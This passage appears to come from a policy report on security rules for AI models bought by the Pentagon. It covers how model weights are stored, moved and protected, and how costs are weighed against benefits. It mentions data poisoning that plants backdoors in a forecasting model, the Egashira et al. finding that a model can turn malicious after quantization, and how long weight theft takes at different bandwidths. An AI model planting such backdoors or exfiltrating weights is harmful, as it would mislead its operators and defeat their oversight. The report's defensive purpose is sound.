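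| **Development:** changes | An outside reviewer approves changes to data and code | Two authorized employees approve each change, in a separate training environment | A small firm may lack a second specialist, while a large one has many insiders to control |
| **Development:** methods | Ordinary confidentiality rules | Access limited by project, with monitoring | The forecasting methods are common, but the frontier methods could help a rival build similar models |
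| **Development:** evaluation | Retrain the model from approved data and compare the forecasts | Secret tests, independent attack teams and examination of the weights | Retraining takes one night for the parts model, but is impractical for the frontier model |
| **Deployment:** weights | Hash check whenever the model starts | Hash check, strict limits on copying, and confidential computing where the hardware allows | A stolen parts model is worth little |
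| **Deployment:** use | Compare each forecast with a simple estimate and have staff review large differences | Narrow permissions, logging, and review of important conclusions | Staff can easily check a number, but not a long analysis |
| **Deployment:** copying through answers | No special control | Detection of large-scale copying on the commercial service | Only the frontier model's abilities are worth the effort |

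The parts model is small enough to allow some better checks than the frontier model does. An assessor could retrain it overnight and see whether the new version gives nearly the same forecasts, which it probably wouldn't if someone had altered the delivered weights. Retraining wouldn't expose poisoned supply records, because the new model would learn the same backdoor. Repeating the frontier model's training might well cost more than its $200 million contract, so its assessor has to depend on records and tests.

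Comparing the model's forecast with a simple estimate closes part of that gap. In the fuel pump example, an estimate based on average past demand might be 38 pumps, so a person would review the model's forecast of 10. The Pentagon could set a lower threshold for review for parts that can ground an aircraft. An attacker might still choose an error just below the threshold, but the resulting shortage would be smaller.

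Banerjee and Aarne would apply their security requirements only to the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare smaller developers the cost. This makes sense for confidential computing, secret tests and professional attack teams, which would use up much of a $3 million contract to protect weights that hardly anyone wants to steal. The argument is weaker for tampering, because a poisoned forecasting program could leave aircraft without parts even if it took little computing to build. A company of 40 people can also afford to log edits, check a hash and review odd forecasts.

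## Setting requirements for storage and transport

Copies of an AI model are kept on the computers that run it, in backups, in archives of old versions and on drives awaiting delivery. Storage means keeping weights, data or code at rest in any of these places. Transport means moving them between sites, companies, networks or devices, over a cable or on a portable drive. The two can overlap, since a drive in a courier's safe overnight is at rest but away from its owner's guards. A workable rule would treat a file as in transport from when it leaves one organization's controlled area until the receiver has checked it.

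Files in storage or transit are easier to protect than a running model in one respect, because nobody needs to read them. A company can keep them encrypted the whole time, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. The requirements therefore deal mostly with who holds the keys and how many copies exist.

### Encryption and custody of keys

At SL1, RAND expects a company to encrypt weights with keys of at least 128 bits, both in storage and when the weights cross an untrusted network. At SL2, it expects 256-bit keys, kept in a system that never stores them in readable form. The storage system matters more than the extra key length. No known computer could try all 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, so attackers look for a copy of the key instead.

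For the adapted open model, the contract should specify whether the contractor or the cloud company holds the keys. If the cloud company holds the files and the keys, one dishonest administrator may be able to take both. If the contractor keeps the keys in its own hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, a thief has to get past two companies. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest splitting a key between two people, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone. Unlike a written two-person rule, this doesn't depend on people choosing to follow it.

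Strict custody can also make data permanently unreadable. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no recovery system for keys, so a lost key means a lost file. This is acceptable for a delivered copy, because the company can send another, but it would be reckless for the only master copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The Pentagon could require unrecoverable keys for the copies it receives and let the developer keep a split recovery key for the master.

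### Copies, access and buildings

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. At SL2, RAND allows copies that the company doesn't track centrally, if it regularly searches its network for any that break the rules. At SL3, the weights must stay in a few centrally managed places, on machines that no other organization uses. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people may be able to make one. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some believed weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

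A limit on copies of a model's weights should include checkpoints, the snapshots that a company saves during training in case a machine fails. A checkpoint from the last week of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A developer could honestly report three copies of the released weights while keeping dozens of late checkpoints on less protected servers.

RAND's SL4 benchmark forbids giving third parties any access to a model's weights. The Pentagon can't put that rule in a contract, because delivering the model to the Pentagon would violate it. A better clause would list each outside organization that may hold a copy of the weights and require all of them to meet the same security level.

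Building requirements also rise with the security level. At SL3, anyone entering from a public area must pass at least two locked entrances or checkpoints to reach the machines, and guards sweep the premises for intruders about every hour. At SL4, the company's machines need a room of their own, with no phones or laptops nearby. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft adopts government alarm standards, which require guards to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open and within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify the building, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives compared with government accreditation. The Pentagon could resolve this uncertainty for its suppliers by accrediting their buildings itself.

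The parts contractor needs far less. SP 800-171 already requires it to protect backups of controlled information, account for drives that leave its premises, and wipe or destroy media before disposal. The contractor still lacks a reliable way to tell whether a backup has changed. A list of hashes, kept on a separate system where backup administrators can't edit it, would provide one at almost no cost.

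### Old versions and proof of deletion

Old versions of a model are easily forgotten, but attackers can still use them. A copy of last year's parts model contains much of what this year's model learned, and a saboteur could restore an old release that has a known flaw. But deleting every old version would make it harder to investigate failures. If the Pentagon discovers in June that a model has given bad forecasts since January, it needs the January version to find out why. A contract could let the supplier keep one encrypted copy of each delivered version for a fixed period and require it to delete all other copies.

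Nobody can prove that a file no longer exists anywhere, because a hidden copy leaves no trace on the machines an inspector examines. But a supplier can prove that it destroyed a particular drive by shredding it in front of a witness and recording the serial number. It can also destroy the key to an encrypted file, which NIST's guidelines on wiping media (SP 800-88) call cryptographic erase. This method works well in a commercial cloud, where the contractor may not know which disks hold its backups. It fails if anyone ever saved the file unencrypted or copied the key, so the supplier should have to show the key's history as well as its destruction.

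A deletion clause for the adapted open model should cover only the manuals, the logs and the fine-tuned part. Proof that the contractor had deleted the base weights would be pointless as long as anyone can download them.

### From the training site to the field

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model at its own data center and sells access from a commercial cloud. The developer then delivers a copy to the Pentagon's classified network, and the Pentagon loads a compressed version onto a rugged server at a forward base. The model moves three times, and each move needs a responsible party, a check and a record.

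Before the first move, the company computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, with the version number and the intended recipient. It then signs the manifest with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key. The signature is necessary because an attacker who can replace a file can also replace a hash sent with it. The receiver needs to get the public key by another route, perhaps in person when the parties sign the contract. The version number prevents an attacker from passing off an old, validly signed release with known weaknesses as the current one.

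| Handoff | Who is responsible | How the receiver checks the file | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site to commercial cloud | The AI company for the weights; the cloud company for the building and machines | Software checks the signature and hashes before the AI company releases the decryption key | Approvals for the new copy, its version, location and time |
| Commercial cloud to classified network | The AI company until a Pentagon officer accepts the file, then the Pentagon | The officer checks the signature and hashes on an isolated computer, scans for malicious code and runs a short test | Serial and seal numbers of the drive, the name of everyone who held it, and a signed receipt |
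| Classified network to field device | The Pentagon | The device checks the signature whenever it loads the model | Device number, version, unit, and date of return or destruction |

During the first move, the weights may cross a long-distance cable. The SL5 draft would put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series at each end, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic. It also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for encrypted weights leaving their protected zone, whereas ordinary government rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The draft prohibits direct connections between "weight enclaves", so any large transfer between them must go on encrypted drives.

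The second move is from the company to the government. Two employees copy the encrypted weights to a drive and seal it in a tamper-evident bag, and a courier takes it to the Pentagon's site. The company sends the key separately, after the receiving officer confirms that the seal is intact, so someone who steals the drive on the way can't read the file. Because some model formats can hide executable code, the officer should accept only a format that holds nothing but numbers. The drive normally can't go back to the company once it has been connected to a classified system, so the Pentagon destroys it and records the destruction.

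The contract has to state exactly when responsibility passes. If the company's duty ended when the courier left and the Pentagon's began only when its officer had checked the file, nobody would be responsible for the storage drive in between. The sender should stay responsible until the receiver accepts the file. Acceptance should have a deadline, perhaps two working days, so that the drive doesn't sit in a mailroom while the company is still liable for it.

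The third move, to a smaller computer, requires someone to compress the weights to fit, for instance from one byte each to half a byte. Compression changes the file, so the original hash and signature no longer match even though nobody has tampered with it. The compressed file therefore needs its own signature. It also needs its own tests, because *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and maliciously after compression. A unit that compressed the model informally to save time would break the chain of verification at the point where mistakes are hardest to correct.

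An enemy could also capture the device. The Pentagon could store the key in a tamper-resistant chip and make the key expire unless headquarters renews it, say every 30 days. However, a unit whose communications were jammed for a month would lose access to its model. The renewal period should depend on the mission, and some units would do better with a weaker model whose capture the Pentagon could tolerate.

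### How outgoing bandwidth limits theft

Encryption at rest doesn't stop someone who breaks into a system where the weights are readable, but a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft. The time it takes is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) at 10 gigabits a second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit a second.

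That figure is too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well at four bits per weight, which halves the file in this example. Many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

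| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At RAND's suggested SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 46 days | 10 years |
| RAND's cautious assumption | 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 9 days | 2 years |

The last column uses RAND's example of a hardware limit, which caps the data leaving through all connections combined at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a value for theirs.

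The limit has to cover total output, because individual quotas add up. In RAND's example for SL3, each researcher gets 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, more than a complete four-bit copy of the one-terabyte model. At SL5, RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, which is also 600 gigabytes a year, but several people must review whatever goes out.

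Whether such a limit is practical depends on how the model is used. If the 150 analysts on the classified network each ask 50 questions a day and the average answer is 4 kilobytes, the answers total 30 megabytes a day, or about 11 gigabytes a year. That is well under the 50 gigabytes that the 5% limit allows. A commercial service that gave 100 million such answers a day would send out 400 gigabytes daily, so it could not operate under the limit. Thiergart and colleagues state that the approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. That would help researchers inside a laboratory much more than a company with millions of customers.

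This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work. Both groups can be right about different systems. The Pentagon could require a strict limit on its own network and in the developer's storage and research systems, and rely on narrow interfaces and monitoring for the public service.

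A limit on outgoing data does not protect small files. At 1 megabit a second, the parts model's 2 million weights, which take up about 8 megabytes, could be sent out in about a minute. The adapted open model's 0.4-gigabyte add-on, the only part worth keeping secret, would take less than an hour. Source code, passwords and descriptions of training methods are small too. The limit also does nothing against a saboteur, who needs to send altered files in.

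An employee who can plug in a memory card could also steal the weights without using the network, since a card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore includes removing or sealing unneeded USB ports and keeping personal devices away from the machines. At SL5, any media that leave the isolated network should hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and RAND suggests optical discs. Even with these measures, a slow connection only delays a thief, who will finish the copy if nobody examines the outgoing traffic for 93 days.

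### Export controls on model weights

The closest the United States has come to binding rules for storing and moving weights is an export regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on January 15, 2025. For the first time, companies would have needed a license to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models with widely available weights and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, closed models weaker than the best open ones. Of the three example systems, the rule would have covered only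 the frontier model, and only until an open model overtook it.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, included a license exception that let companies based in the United States or one of 18 allies and partners store controlled model weights in most other countries if the facility met security conditions. The facility's controls had to be consistent with FedRAMP High, and an accredited outside assessor had to check them every year. Companies had to rate weights and proprietary training techniques high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which left no room for tailoring. They also had to keep weights on machines that no other organization used, run an insider threat program and vet anyone who entered the data center unescorted.

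The rule limited bandwidth more flexibly than RAND's fixed percentages do. A company had to work out how much output each interface to the weights legitimately needed, then cap the interface at that rate. If someone could still extract all the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning, with protection against copying the model through its answers. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about half a megabit a second. The Pentagon could borrow this test, since it adjusts to the model's size and doesn't force a busy public service to meet an impossible cap. But it should apply the test only where theft matters, because nearly every connection to the tiny parts model would fail it.

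The rule's transport requirements were much more detailed for chips than for weights. Data center operators had to use approved shippers, keep an unbroken chain of custody, inspect deliveries, and report theft or tampering within 30 days. They were also responsible for "other items subject to export control" in transit, which could include weights, but the rule did not require signatures, hashes or separate delivery of keys. It also stated that it did not prevent companies from intentionally publishing weights, so a developer could have needed a license to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish its weights.

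BIS never enforced the security conditions. It gave companies a year to meet them, but on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's other requirements would have applied, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had only promised a formal notice and a replacement, so Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* is more precise than the many accounts that call the announcement a rescission. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 that would have rescinded parts of the framework, then withdrew it the next month. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a replacement and would concentrate on new rules.

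The AI Diffusion Rule thus remains legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of this after GAO, the congressional watchdog, issued a decision on the announcement that the rule would not be enforced. The firm noted that the government has five years to pursue violations, although companies could argue that they had relied on the announcement. A developer that sends controlled weights abroad today therefore takes a small legal risk, which a later administration could increase.

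Other export rules still matter to Pentagon suppliers. Licensing requirements for advanced chips remain in place, including for foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Separate arms export rules apply to technical data about military equipment, and they could affect the adapted open model if the manuals used to adapt it cover combat aircraft. It isn't settled whether weights trained on such manuals are themselves technical data. A cautious contractor would assume they are, and would benefit from a provision for unclassified technical data. Sending such data abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it from sender to recipient and it stays out of countries such as China and Russia.

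In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on some AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but would not need it to let foreigners use the model through a website or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The American rule similarly treated a copy of the weights as more dangerous than access to a model, and did not restrict published weights. The Chinese controls could prevent some future base models from ever becoming available for a Pentagon contractor to download.

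### The comparison with nuclear material

Governments have long experience of storing and moving things that must not be stolen, and nuclear material is the best-known case. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2011) sorts material into three categories by type and quantity. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium is Category I, which gets the strictest protection. Between 500 grams and 2 kilograms is Category II, and smaller amounts down to 15 grams are Category III.

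The guidance has separate requirements for transport because a truck has no fence or vault around it. Shippers should keep journeys and transfers short, vary times and routes, check that everyone involved is trustworthy, and tell as few people as possible about the plan. These measures would also make sense for a drive carrying the frontier model. The guidance also supports the basic method of tailoring, since a laboratory with 20 grams of plutonium doesn't need the defenses of a weapons plant.

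A nuclear site can detect theft by weighing and counting its material and investigating any shortfall. This doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the inventory complete. Recovering a stolen drive also doesn't remove the danger as recovering stolen plutonium does, because the thief may have copied the drive first. A register of authorized copies still helps find forgotten ones, but detecting theft requires records of who used the keys and how much data left the building.

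Model weights are easier to protect in transit than plutonium, which can't be made harmless for the journey, because a company can encrypt the weights and send the key separately. The risk is greater at either end, when someone decrypts the file. A rule-writer who copied the nuclear approach too closely would require heavy spending on armed escorts and too little on securing the computer that decrypts the weights.

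The military's handling of secret codes is a closer parallel. From the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union copies of the key lists that the Navy used to encrypt its messages. Because the originals stayed in place, no inventory revealed the loss for about 17 years. The government now requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles its most sensitive keys, and it replaces keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working on new messages. A developer can't cancel stolen model weights this way, so they keep working for the thief and lose their value only as better models appear.

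## Weighing security against cost and delay

Strict security for the frontier model could cost tens of millions of dollars and delay its delivery by months. The rule-writer therefore has to judge whether each requirement is worth the expense and delay, and the cost-benefit clause of Section 1513 legally requires that judgment.

### What the Pentagon has to compare

The cost-benefit clause, as reproduced by AGORA, lists costs to the Pentagon and the country but not a contractor's own expenses. Those expenses count only if they lead the contractor to raise its prices, stop selling to the Pentagon or fall behind foreign rivals. Higher prices are likely. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), a Pentagon official predicted that contractors would pass the cost of complying with CMMC "on to the government".

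For the "trade space analysis", the Pentagon would draw up several packages of requirements, estimate the cost, delay and remaining risk of each, and show what it would give up by choosing one over another.

Congress wants the analysis done "in a transparent manner" but doesn't say who should see it. Publishing all of it would be unwise, because an estimate of how easily someone could steal from a particular supplier would help thieves. The Pentagon could publish its method and cost figures and show the threat estimates only to Congress and cleared contractors.

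### A break-even test

A simple formula makes the comparison concrete. A requirement is worth imposing if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + D

Here p₀ is the probability of a loss without the requirement, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the size of the loss, C is the cost of compliance, and D is the cost of delay. To be justified, the requirement must therefore lower the probability of a loss by at least (C + D) / L.

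Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a requirement for the frontier model costs $40 million and delays the model by two months, and that each month of delay costs $30 million. The total cost is $100 million. If theft or sabotage of the model would do $5 billion of damage, the requirement is worth its cost when it lowers the probability of that loss by more than two percentage points.

| Illustrative assumptions | Total cost | Fall in probability needed |
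|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $100 million | 2 points |
| Compliance costs double, to $80 million | $140 million | 2.8 points |
| The delay doubles, to four months | $160 million | 3.2 points |
| No delay | $40 million | 0.8 points |
| The loss is $500 million | $100 million | 20 points |
| The loss is $50 billion | $100 million | 0.2 points |

Whether a security requirement is worth its cost usually depends on the size of the potential loss and how much the requirement actually lowers the probability of theft. Estimates of the damage from a stolen model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Estimates of compliance costs are unlikely to be that far off, because a company can get quotes for guards and encryption devices. If open-weight models caught up and the loss from theft fell from $5 billion to $1 billion, the same requirement would have to lower the probability of theft by ten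 percentage points, rather than two, to justify its cost.

A requirement can't remove more risk than there was to begin with. If the frontier model had only a 1% chance of being stolen or altered, the $100 million requirement wouldn't be worth its cost even if it eliminated that risk. A requirement that halved the risk would be worth its cost only if the original risk was above 4%.

The cost of delay depends on whose work slows down. Suppose that each of the 150 analysts using the frontier model costs the government $15,000 a month and that the model doubles their output. A month without it then costs about $2.25 million, and the requirement has to lower the risk by only 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the requirement slowed the company's whole research program, at perhaps $300 million a month, it would have to lower the risk by 12.8 points. Congress mentioned both development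 and deployment, so the Pentagon should estimate the two kinds of delay separately. It can also avoid some delay, for example by having the company finish background checks while the model is still in training.

### Why theft is so hard to predict

Companies have little history from which to calculate the probability of theft. If ten leading developers had each gone three years without a known theft of model weights, the record would cover 30 company-years. Under a statistical rule of thumb, the highest probability consistent with n trials and no events, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which here is 10% a year. The true risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10%, so the record can't show whether a security requirement would save several times its cost or never recover it.

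Even that range holds only if companies notice and report thefts. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, points out that a company with weak security may never find out that hackers have taken its technology. Past thefts are also a poor guide to future risk when newer models are worth much more to a thief.

Thieves adapt to security measures, which makes theft harder to predict than fires or floods. Suppose a thief could break into a company's storage system or bribe an employee with equal ease. Fixing the storage system alone might not lower the probability of theft at all, because the thief would turn to bribery. Controls against bribery alone might fail for the same reason. The two controls would reduce the risk only if used together, so a rule-writer who tested each one separately could wrongly reject both.

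The formula is useful even when nobody knows the exact probability. Experts who can't say whether the risk is 3% or 12% may still agree that a set of controls would lower it by more than two percentage points.

### Comparing packages of requirements

Because controls depend on each other, the Pentagon should compare whole packages of controls. The next table compares packages for the frontier model, again using invented figures. It assumes a potential loss of $5 billion, a 6% chance of that loss under existing security, and a cost of $30 million for each month of delay.

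| Package | Compliance | Delay | Total cost | Remaining risk | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: two-person approval, a register of copies, hash checks | $10 million | None | $10 million | 4% | $100 million | $90 million |
| Middle: basic package plus separate storage with limited bandwidth | $40 million | 2 months | $100 million | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |
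| Strict: middle package plus an isolated research network | $80 million | 4 months | $200 million | 1.5% | $225 million | $25 million |

All three packages pass the break-even test, but the middle one has the highest net benefit. Moving from the middle package to the strict one costs another $100 million and avoids only $25 million more in expected losses. A Pentagon office that compared the strict package only with existing security would approve it and give up $75 million in net benefit.

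The ranking changes with the size of the loss. For a $2 billion loss, the basic package is best and the other two cost more than they save. For a $25 billion loss, the strict package is slightly better than the others. If an official and a contractor disagree about which package to use, a table like this can show whether they disagree about engineering or about how much harm a theft would do.

### Losses to the supplier and to the country

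A company considering its own interests would often choose weaker security than the country needs. Suppose the frontier model's developer would bear only $500 million of the $5 billion loss, through lost sales and a damaged reputation, but the whole $100 million cost of the requirement. The requirement would have to lower the risk by 20 percentage points for the developer to break even. A ten-point reduction would save the developer $50 million on average and the country much more, but the developer would lose money by adopting the requirement voluntarily.

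Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in general terms that companies bear most of the cost of security, while the harm from too little of it may fall on a whole country or the world. A company that acts alone may also slow its research and lose customers to less careful rivals. He therefore wants companies to improve security together, so that none falls behind by going first. ARI, a campaign group that advocated Section 1513, expects the section's purchasing rules to create a market incentive for secure design.

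The gap between private and public losses can be just as wide for a cheap model. If someone altered the parts contractor's forecasts, the contractor might lose its $3 million contract, while the resulting shortages might cost the Pentagon $20 million in grounded aircraft. Integrity controls costing $60,000 would have to lower the risk of tampering by two percentage points to break even for the contractor, but by only 0.3 points to break even for the Pentagon. The Pentagon could offer to cover the $60,000 in the contract price.

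### What CMMC was expected to cost

CMMC is the best real evidence on cost, because the Pentagon published estimates for it and then heard from the companies that had to comply. The Federal Register (2025) gives the dates: the Pentagon issued the rule that created the program in October 2024, and it took effect that December. That rule estimated these costs, here rounded, for each company:

| CMMC requirement | Small company | Larger company |
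|---|---|---|
| Level 1, yearly self-assessment | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Level 2, self-assessment, per three-year cycle | $37,000 | $49,000 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, per three-year cycle | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3, government assessment, per three-year cycle, in addition to Level 2 | $13,000 | $44,000 |
| Level 3, putting the extra controls in place | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year |

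The cost figures for Levels 1 and 2 cover only proving compliance. The Pentagon left out the cost of the controls themselves because existing contract clauses already required them. That is correct accounting for a new rule, but it made the program look cheap to officials, while companies that had never put all the controls in place faced the added expense of doing so.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated a much higher cost for outside certification, up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to an alert from the law firm Troutman (2026). That would be about a fifth of the parts contractor's $3 million contract, compared with 3.5% under the Pentagon's estimate. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* warns that some critics confuse the price of an outside assessment with other, larger compliance costs. Anyone citing a single "cost of CMMC" should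 therefore say what it includes.

Level 2 certification also takes about 526 hours of staff time, or 13 weeks for one full-time employee, according to a 2024 Pentagon filing reproduced on omb.report. In a firm of 40 people, that employee may also maintain the model. An assessment costs a larger company only slightly more than a small one, so for the frontier model's developer it would come to about 0.06% of a $200 million contract.

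A shortage of assessors could have added delay. CSIS counted 92 authorized assessment organizations with 633 assessors, while the Pentagon expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside Level 2 assessment eventually. If each company were assessed every three years, each organization would have to complete about 280 assessments a year, more than one every working day. A company could meet every requirement and still lose months waiting for an assessment. The shortage could be worse for AI assessments, which also need people who understand data poisoning and model weights.

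### The suspension of Phase 2

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second was to regularly require third-party Level 2 assessments from November 10, 2026, and the last was to extend the program to all relevant contracts in 2028. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) urged the Pentagon to address external factors that could impede the program.

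On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reported that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many companies out of defense work, and that compliance would cost small businesses an estimated $7 billion or more. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the suspension memo, in which Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to add suppliers quickly. Self-assessments continue, and contractors must still follow SP 800-171.

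A new task force had 60 days to review the program, and the Pentagon asked the public for comments. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that more than half supported the pause and some reform, and that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "really, really hard and inappropriately hard". Companies that expected to save money had a reason to respond, so the count is weak evidence of whether the assessments were worth their cost.

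The responses helped explain what companies were spending money on. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 from defense companies. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some complained about the price of assessments. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* judged that the Pentagon probably halted the program partly because businesses were struggling to meet existing standards. Dropping outside assessments doesn't remove the cost of meeting those standards, unless companies respond by neglecting the controls.

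Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that its suppliers follow the rules, and Davies conceded that the Pentagon still has to solve this. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment organizations, defended third-party verification but supported cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon CIO, opposed any loosening of the standard, as her title, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), suggests. In December 2026, a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, alleging that it bypassed public rulemaking when it suspended the checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). The assessors have a financial interest in the outcome, but their question about proof is still fair.

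The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October. According to Hive Systems, they include more consistent guidance for assessors, clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security frameworks and a possible restart of a narrower Phase 2. The Pentagon had not approved any of these options by the end of October. Davies promised in July to publish the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), but the Pentagon had apparently not done so by early December.

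Officials and companies have argued in detail about the cost side of the break-even formula, but neither group appears to have published an estimate of how much outside assessments reduce the probability of a theft. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to consider both the costs and the security benefit. It should count only the costs that a new AI rule adds. The parts contractor already has to follow SP 800-171, so that expense shouldn't count against a new requirement to check the model's hash.

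The Pentagon can reduce costs without weakening security by making clear what its rules cover. Its CIO's office has acknowledged complaints that inconsistent marking of controlled unclassified information causes problems for suppliers. A company that can't tell which files are sensitive may protect all of them at great expense, or miss some. The same could happen with AI if a contract refers to "all associated components" without listing them. For the adapted open model, a one-page list that separates the public base weights from the fine-tuned part could save more than weakening the encryption rule.

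### The pressure for speed

Pentagon policy in 2026 strongly discourages delay. Lawfare reports that Hegseth's January AI strategy memo calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows the growth of AI capabilities. A security requirement that delayed a model by two months would be an obvious target for the board.

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is more balanced. The Washington Examiner commentary interprets the order and the CMMC suspension as an attempt to move faster and cut bureaucracy while keeping real security requirements. The consultant Chuck Brooks argues in *Why Cybersecurity Matters for America's AI Leadership* (2026) that the order rejects a choice between innovation and regulation because "secure AI is competitive AI". He also describes the order's process for evaluating the cybersecurity of certain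 frontier models. These evaluations could give the Pentagon better estimates of risk than it has now, if the results reach the people who write its contract rules.

The 120 days that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 allowed for speeding up AI purchases ended on October 3, while the Section 1513 security framework has no deadline. An office responsible for both will probably work on faster purchasing first. Purchasing staff could then agree to contract terms that have to be renegotiated later to meet the security rules, which would cause some of the delay the memorandum is meant to prevent.

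Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favor speed, and they say Congress may have to be "dogged" in checking that it does the statutory weighing rigorously and takes adversarial tampering seriously. Their concern is reasonable, because an official can make almost any requirement fail by assuming a high enough cost of delay. At $500 million a month, it would take a fall of almost 21 points to justify the two-month delay in the break-even example. The Pentagon could legitimately use such a figure, but it should have to explain where the figure came from.

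There is still some case for speed. If analysts miss a threat because a security review held up a better model, the harm is as real as the harm from a theft. Officials can underestimate this harm, as they can undetected theft, because nobody may ever trace it to the review.

### When theft costs more of the lead than delay

Supporters of strict security reply that the country also loses its technological lead if a model is stolen. Brundage accepts that better security will sometimes cause delays, but argues that on balance it would help the United States stay ahead.

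The same break-even method can test this argument, with the lead measured in months. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of a rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A requirement that slowed American research by two months would certainly lose a third of the lead, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the probability of theft by more than 33 percentage points. If it slowed research by only two weeks, a reduction of about eight points would be enough. With a three-month lead, the two-month delay would require a reduction of about 67 points.

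These figures probably overstate the case for security in one respect. A thief who takes only the weights gets a single model, which still needs expensive chips to run, while the developer keeps its staff and methods and goes on to build a better one. But the figures understate the case in another respect, because one investment in security can protect several models. If the two-month delay happened once, the company later made up the time, and the new controls protected five successive models, the requirement would need a fall of only about seven points for each model.

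Many requirements, such as checking hashes, tracking copies and sealing a drive before delivery, take little of a researcher's time, so concern about technological leadership is a weak reason to omit them. Limiting which researchers can use the weights, or requiring all experiments to run on an isolated network, could slow research considerably, so these rules need much stronger evidence to justify them.

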